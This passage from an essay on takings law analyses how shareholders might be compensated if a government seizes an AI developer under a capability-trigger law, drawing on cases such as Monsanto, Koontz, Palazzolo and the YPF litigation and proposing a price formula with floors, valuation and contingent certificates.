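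### Investors who knew and investors who didn't

Frank Michelman, a law professor, gave the classic version of that argument in 1967, and Miceli and Segerson restate it. Someone who buys land during a public debate about restricting it pays less because of the threat. If the restriction comes, the buyer "got exactly what he meant to buy", and compensating him would be like refunding a losing lottery ticket. A California court reasoned similarly about zoning in 1975.

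If the law fixes the payment for Firm F at $100 a share, an investor who buys at $84 has an 80% chance of ending up with $80 and a 20% chance of $100. That averages $84, so she has taken a fair bet on published terms. If a court later awarded her $180 a share, she would receive $80 more than the law had promised.

This reasoning is somewhat circular, however. She paid $84 only because she expected the state to pay $100. If everyone had expected $180, she would have paid $100 and the government could not point to a discount. She had notice of the terms, so she has no complaint if the state keeps to them, but that doesn't show the terms were fair.

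Some critics think investors had warning of government intervention even without a law. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) during the dispute over Fable 5, argued that anyone betting on these companies should have seen it coming. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. Porcaro thinks the industry may have only itself to blame if it is seized, because it has insisted for years that nobody should trust it to wield such power alone.

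Investors may even be paying for the prospect of the event that would trigger a takeover. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself, and a law might well list that ability as a trigger. Investors who bought shares hoping for it could not be very surprised if the state intervened.

These warnings do show that investors should have expected regulation, and perhaps a takeover, but they don't indicate what price the state would pay. Porcaro himself thinks Anthropic's filing, although it discusses extinction, may have left out the risk that the government would seize control cheaply. Somebody who expects the state to take a company can still expect it to pay what the company is worth, since the Constitution normally requires that. Jacobin's complaint of inconsistency applies to a few executives, not to the many other shareholders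 who never made such predictions.

People who bought before the law have a much stronger complaint. Michelman's lottery ticket argument applies only to buyers who got a discount, and somebody who paid $100 for a share of Firm F got none. Miceli and Segerson show that the earlier owner's loss equals the chance of a taking multiplied by the shortfall in compensation. For Firm F that is 0.2 × (180 − 100) = $16 a share, or $160bn in total. Selling doesn't avoid the loss, because the buyer will pay only $84. Whoever held the shares when the news came out bears the loss, even if the state never takes over the company.

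The government can reply that new laws move share prices all the time and it doesn't compensate anyone. Nobody reimbursed Nvidia's shareholders for their 9% loss in November. Owners of AI shares also gain from many policies, such as public spending on research, without giving the money back. If shareholders could claim compensation for every fall in value, Congress could hardly legislate.

That is a good reason not to pay shareholders for losses from ordinary regulation. A trigger law is different because the shares fall on the expectation that the state may take the company for less than its value. The $16 is the underpayment multiplied by its probability, and shareholders lose it before any takeover happens.

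Congress could pay the early holders $160bn when the law passes, but there would be an 80% chance that the takeover never happens. Miceli and Segerson think that compensating every owner as soon as a threat appears would be very costly to carry out. They favor paying only the owners whose property the state restricts or takes, because the share or land price will already reflect the compensation that buyers expect. If investors trust the state to pay $1,800bn in a takeover, Firm F's shares stay at $100 and the early holders lose nothing, whether they sell or not. This full payment would cost the state an extra $800bn if the takeover happens. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is $160bn, the same amount that the early holders would otherwise lose. A later top-up payment could protect them in part.

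## Agreeing the price before any trigger is reached

Shareholders would have little reason to complain about a price they had freely accepted. An AI developer could agree to the price in a contract with the government, as a condition of a licence, or in its charter, the founding document that sets out the rights attached to each share.

### A contract with the government

In return for chips, land or a loan guarantee, Firm F could sell the government an option to buy the company at an agreed price if a model met the trigger. Managers can't sell other people's shares, so they would have to put the deal to a shareholder vote, which can bind the minority too.

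Private companies have made conditional deals of this kind. In 2019 Canada's Canopy Growth paid $300m for the right to take over Acreage, an American cannabis company like itself, if the United States legalized cannabis. Acreage's shareholders approved a price of 0.5818 Canopy shares for each of theirs. Both companies' shares then fell sharply, and in 2020, little more than a year after agreeing the terms, the companies renegotiated the price and added a minimum for some of the shares.

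A contract would also bind the government, at least to pay damages. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising the buyers favorable accounting rules. Congress withdrew those rules in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages for breaking its promise. But officials can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided, so Congress would have to authorize any option on a company the size of Firm F.

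From the 1990s until 2018, the British government signed contracts under which private companies built and ran hospitals, schools and prisons, typically for 25 to 30 years. The Treasury's standard terms let the public body end a contract early, and the payment depends on the reason.

| Why the contract ends | What lenders get | What shareholders get |
|---|---|---|
| The public body chooses to end it, or breaks it | Full repayment | The return they were promised, or the market value of their stake, depending on the contract |
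| An event beyond either side's control | Full repayment | The money they put in, minus dividends received |
| The company fails to perform | Repayment out of what the rest of the contract is worth | Anything left over |

Suppose shareholders put £100m into a hospital company, expected 12% a year and have received no dividends after five years. If their contract entitles them to that return, they get about £176m when the public body chooses to end the contract. They get £100m if an event beyond anyone's control ends it, and possibly nothing if the company has failed.

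A trigger agreement could copy two of these ideas. It could set a lower payment for a company that had hidden its test results than for one that had reported them honestly. It could also promise lenders full repayment, so that talk of a takeover would not deter them.

The promised return is much less useful. It suits a hospital because the contract fixes most of the income in advance. If investors put $150bn into Firm F three years ago and the contract promised them 25% a year, they would get about $293bn for a company worth $1,800bn. Investors might accept such terms at the beginning. OpenAI's first outside investors agreed in 2019 to a cap of 100 times their money, though the company later dropped its caps.

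### What Monsanto gave up for a licence

The main precedent for licence conditions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit data about its safety. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6m on such data. Congress let the agency use one company's data when judging a rival's application, and release much of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that both practices took its trade secrets.

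The Court agreed that trade secrets are property. Whether the government had to pay for using them depended on the assurances in the law when Monsanto submitted each batch of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Would later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about how the agency could use the data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The agency would keep trade secrets confidential and not use them for rivals | Yes, if it broke that promise and Monsanto did not get adequate compensation |
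| From October 1, 1978 | Rivals could benefit after ten years, and the public could see much of the safety data at any time | No |

For the newest data, the justices reasoned that Monsanto had known the terms and chosen to submit the data in exchange for the right to sell its products. That was enough to defeat its claim for compensation, as long as the terms were "rationally related to a legitimate Government interest". Justice O'Connor disagreed about releasing the oldest data to the public. She thought Monsanto had good reason to expect secrecy, because a general criminal law had forbidden officials to reveal trade secrets even before 1972.

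Congress had also provided a way to set the price. A rival that relied on Monsanto's data within 15 years of Monsanto submitting it usually had to offer to pay for it. If the two companies couldn't agree, either could start binding arbitration, and an owner that refused to take part lost its claim to payment. The Court held that Monsanto had to go through arbitration before it sued the government, and could then sue only for any loss in its secrets' market value that the award didn't cover.

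A year later, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, the U.S. Supreme Court let Congress make these awards almost impossible to appeal. But that dispute was over what one company should pay another. An owner claiming constitutional compensation from the government would have a better case for a full court hearing. Musser still recommends an arbitration step in AI laws, because it makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law or question the amount.

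Firm F's protection would depend on the exact wording of each licence. Suppose the government promised in a 2027 licence never to use the company's weights, but reserved the right in a 2029 licence to use them for a fee. Models submitted under the two licences would then have different protection, and the government could have to pay a lot for a careless promise in the earlier one.

### How much a licence can demand

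In *Horne*, the Supreme Court treated *Monsanto* as a decision about dangerous products and refused to extend it to raisins. According to Musser, scholars disagree even about trade secrets. Some think a company has no claim if the government never promised secrecy, while others think the government can't require a company to give up its property in exchange for a licence.

The second group relies on the rule against unconstitutional conditions, which stops the government from using a permit to extract something it would otherwise have to pay for. The Supreme Court has developed this rule mainly in disputes over building permits. The government may attach a demand to a permit only if the demand is connected, and roughly proportional, to the harm the project would cause.

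In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), Florida landowner Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of wetland and offered to protect about 11 more. The water district told him to build on only one acre or pay to improve public wetlands miles away. He refused both, and the district denied his permit. The Court held that the two requirements apply even when the government asks for money or turns the applicant down. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county charged George Sheetz a $23,420 traffic fee before he could put up a prefabricated house. The county argued that the requirements did not cover fees set by legislation. All nine justices disagreed, but they left open whether a legislature must tailor a general fee to each applicant as closely as an official must tailor an individual demand.

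Suppose Firm F's licence says that the government may buy the company for $1,000bn if a model meets the trigger. The company would then be worth $1,800bn, so the condition in effect requires a discount of $800bn. The takeover is closely connected to the danger, but the discount is harder to defend. In the earlier example, making the company bear the full risk of a disaster would have reduced its value to $1,320bn. On those figures, the government could argue that $480bn of the discount was proportional to the harm, but it could not say the same of the other $320bn.

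It is unclear whether courts would apply requirements designed for building permits to an AI licence. If they did, Congress could not avoid them by putting the condition in a statute. A licence that set a fair price would be much safer, because it would demand very little from the shareholders.

### Buying property under a law that already exists

*Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) makes it difficult for the government to argue that everyone who bought shares after the trigger law passed had accepted its terms. Anthony Palazzolo's company bought coastal marshland in 1959, the state restricted building on such land in 1971, and Palazzolo personally became the owner in 1978. Rhode Island's courts held that he could not challenge a rule older than his ownership. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, because otherwise a state could protect any restriction from challenge by waiting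 for the property to change hands. Palazzolo's knowledge of the rule could still count against him, and he lost in a state court in 2005.

Shares change hands often, so within a few years most of Firm F's shareholders would have bought their shares after the trigger law took effect. Under *Palazzolo*, the government could not defeat their claims for that reason alone.

Bank owners have done much worse. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992), federal officials had taken over a savings and loan association, including its offices. Its owner compared the occupation to the cable equipment on Jean Loretto's roof. The Federal Circuit denied the owner any compensation. It held that the association had accepted federal deposit insurance and the regulation that came with it, so it had no right to keep officials out once the legal conditions for a takeover were met.

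The same court decided *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* in 1994. A federal regulator had closed a New York bank in 1985 after finding liabilities missing from its books. The owner argued that the bank had been solvent, but the judges held that investors in such a closely regulated business could not have expected compensation for a closure of this kind.

In *Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2022), the Federal Circuit rejected takings claims by shareholders of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, partly because the companies had lost the right to exclude the government from their property. The government had taken control of both companies in September 2008, only weeks after Congress passed the law that allowed it. From 2013 the Treasury collected nearly all their profits.

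These decisions are the best American support for a cheap takeover under a law passed in advance. The government would say that AI developers, like banks, knew officials could step in under defined conditions. But a bank's receiver uses the bank's assets to repay depositors and other creditors, and any surplus belongs to the owners. A state that took over Firm F would keep a valuable business. Banks also get deposit insurance in return for supervision, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed about $187bn of public money. Firm F has received nothing comparable. A court would probably follow *Horne* and treat the seizure of Firm F's shares as a taking, at least until AI developers have been under close supervision for much longer.

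### YPF's promise to its shareholders

A charter can also promise shareholders a minimum price. Argentina tried this when it privatized its oil company, YPF, in 1993. To reassure investors, the government approved bylaws under which anyone who acquired a large block of shares had to make a cash offer for all the remaining shares. The threshold for the government itself was 49%.

The bylaws, which YPF publishes on its website, set the minimum offer at the highest of four prices:

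- the most the bidder had paid for a share in the previous two years;
- the highest closing price in the previous 30 days;
- that closing price, multiplied by the bidder's highest purchase price in the previous two years and divided by the market price just before that period began;
- earnings per share over the last four quarters, multiplied by the highest price-to-earnings ratio of the previous two years, or the current ratio if that was higher.

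The earnings rule protects shareholders if rumors of a takeover push the share price down. Suppose a company earns $3 a share and its share price falls from $42 to $24. If the price stays near $24 for more than a month, the 30-day rule gives only about $24, but the earnings rule still gives $42 because the shares had recently traded at 14 times earnings.

The Second Circuit's *Petersen Energía Inversora v. Argentine Republic* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. In April 2012, after weeks of rumors had driven down YPF's share price, the government announced that it would take 51% of the company from the Spanish firm Repsol. It took control the same day and made no offer to anyone else. A deputy minister, Axel Kicillof, called the requirement to make such an offer a "bear trap" and said it would be "stupid" to follow the bylaws. The bylaws barred shares acquired in this way from voting,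 but the government voted them anyway. Repsol eventually settled for $5bn.

Petersen, an investor with about 25% of YPF's shares, had borrowed heavily to buy them and relied on dividends to pay the interest. When the dividends stopped, it defaulted and became insolvent. Burford Capital, which finances lawsuits, bought a 70% interest in Petersen's claim for €15m. It later acquired the claim of Eton Park, a hedge fund with about 3% of the shares.

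In September 2023 Judge Loretta Preska of the federal court in New York ordered Argentina to pay the two investors $8.4bn in damages and $7.7bn in interest. The $16.1bn total was about 45% of Argentina's national budget for 2024. Even with a written formula, the parties needed a trial to decide whether the government gained control on April 16 or May 7, because the price depended on the date.

On March 27, 2026, the Second Circuit reversed the judgment two to one. Nobody disputed that Argentina had broken the bylaws, but the majority held that bylaws are rules for running a company and do not normally let one shareholder sue another for damages. They added that Argentina's expropriation law bars outsiders from bringing claims that "impede the expropriation or its effects". In a 1975 case, Argentina's highest court had refused to enforce a contract that required a city to give an electricity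 company five years' notice before taking it over. Judge José Cabranes dissented, mainly because he thought Preska, after more than ten years on the case, was better placed to interpret Argentine law.

The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in June. Burford's side asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear it on September 30, the last possible day, according to Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026). MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026) reports that Preska formally cancelled her judgment in October, and that Burford has also started arbitration at the World Bank's investment tribunal. iProfesional's *Juicio por YPF* (2026) reports that by December 2 Argentina had asked the Supreme Court to reject the petition.

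An American court might not follow the reasoning based on Argentina's expropriation law, because under *Winstar* the US government must pay for broken promises. The point about bylaws is more worrying for AI investors, since the majority thought American law was similar. If the requirement that the government pay $155 a share appeared only in Firm F's charter, shareholders might be unable to enforce it. They would need the government to promise the payment in a signed contract.

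A charter binds the shareholders more effectively. Delaware law lets a company issue shares that it can buy back at a set price when a specified event happens, as long as at least one voting share remains. If Firm F were a Delaware company, its charter could provide for the company to redeem every ordinary share with Treasury money once a model met the trigger, leaving the government with the one remaining share. People who bought such shares would never have owned a right to more than the set price. But this works only if the company adopts the term freely. If Congress required the term for a licence, shareholders could challenge it as an unconstitutional condition.

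### Terms for Firm F

Suppose Firm F's shareholders are willing to vote for such an agreement. The company is worth $1,000bn before anyone expects a takeover. If a model meets the trigger, the company will be worth $1,550bn, excluding any value added by the government's emergency demand or by hopes of a generous buyout. The agreement could have four parts.

The starting point is the average share price over the six months before the negotiations became public, which is $100. Ending the period that early keeps rumors of the deal out of the average. But the price will go out of date, as Canopy's did within about a year, so the agreement should use it only to set a minimum and require a new vote every two years.

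The minimum price, called the floor, is 80% of that average, or $80 a share. The government pays it on the day it takes control. The floor protects shareholders if officials frighten away customers and lenders before the takeover, and it gives employees who own stock some certainty. A floor of $100 would be risky, because Firm F is worth only $80 a share if it misses the trigger, and managers whose research was disappointing could gain by building something dangerous. Even at $80, managers of a company that had since lost most of its value would be tempted to do the same, and taxpayers would overpay for the company.

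An independent valuer then has six months to value the parts of the business that already have customers, including any signed contracts for the new model. The agreement tells the valuer to assume that the company will stay private and to ignore the government's special demand. This brings the price up to date, but two honest valuers could still differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. To narrow the gap, the agreement could have each side submit a figure and make the valuer choose the one closer to its own estimate. If the valuer thinks the business is worth $1,150bn, shareholders who ask for $1,350bn will beat a government that offers $900bn but lose to one that offers $1,000bn, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. For simplicity, this section assumes that the valuer chooses a figure of $1,150bn.

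The remaining $400bn depends on how well the new model sells, which nobody knows yet. The agreement covers that part with a contingent payment, which the government owes only if the technology later earns it. Each shareholder gets a tradable certificate that passes on the model's further commercial profits for ten years. If there is a 40% chance that those profits are worth $1,000bn in today's money and a 60% chance that there are none, the certificates are worth $400bn in total.

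| What happens | Floor | Added by the valuer | Later payments, in today's money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model sells well | $800bn | $350bn | $1,000bn | $2,150bn |
| The new model earns nothing more | $800bn | $350bn | None | $1,150bn |
| Threats cut the business to $600bn, and the model earns nothing more | $800bn | None | None | $800bn |

The first two outcomes average $1,550bn, about what a court should award under the project rule. If investors trusted the agreement and ignored the risk of the third outcome, the shares would fall only from $100 to $95 when the agreement was signed (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 155). With a fixed payment of $100 a share, they would fall to $84. The government could make up the $5 loss with an initial fee of $50bn or something else of equal value, much as Canopy paid for its option.

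The bankrupt railroads that received Conrail securities in the 1970s got a similar promise. The securities included "certificates of value", under which the government would make up the difference if the Conrail shares turned out to be worth less than the property it had taken.

Drug companies often use contingent payments in takeovers because nobody knows whether an experimental drug will succeed. Their experience suggests two problems. When Sanofi bought Genzyme in 2011, it promised Genzyme's shareholders up to $14 a share extra if a multiple sclerosis drug did well. The shareholders later accused Sanofi of not trying hard enough to sell the drug, and Sanofi paid $315m to settle in 2019. When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene, it promised Celgene's shareholders $9 a share extra if regulators approved three drugs by set dates. One approval came 36 days late, in February 2021, and the holders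 of the payment rights lost about $6.4bn.

The agreement can avoid the Celgene problem fairly easily by paying a share of profits instead of a lump sum for meeting a deadline. The Sanofi problem would be worse with a government, which might have taken Firm F to keep its model off the market. A government would also have no reason to earn profits if it had to pass them all on, so the agreement could let it keep half in return for paying more at the start. The agreement could also count official use of the model as a sale at the price a private customer would pay. If the government shelves the model because it is too dangerous for anyone to sell, the certificates should pay nothing, but the holders will dispute whether that was the real reason.

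The certificates would also give their holders a financial interest in a wider release. Many holders would be the company's researchers, and the government would probably rely on their advice when deciding whether the model was safe to sell.
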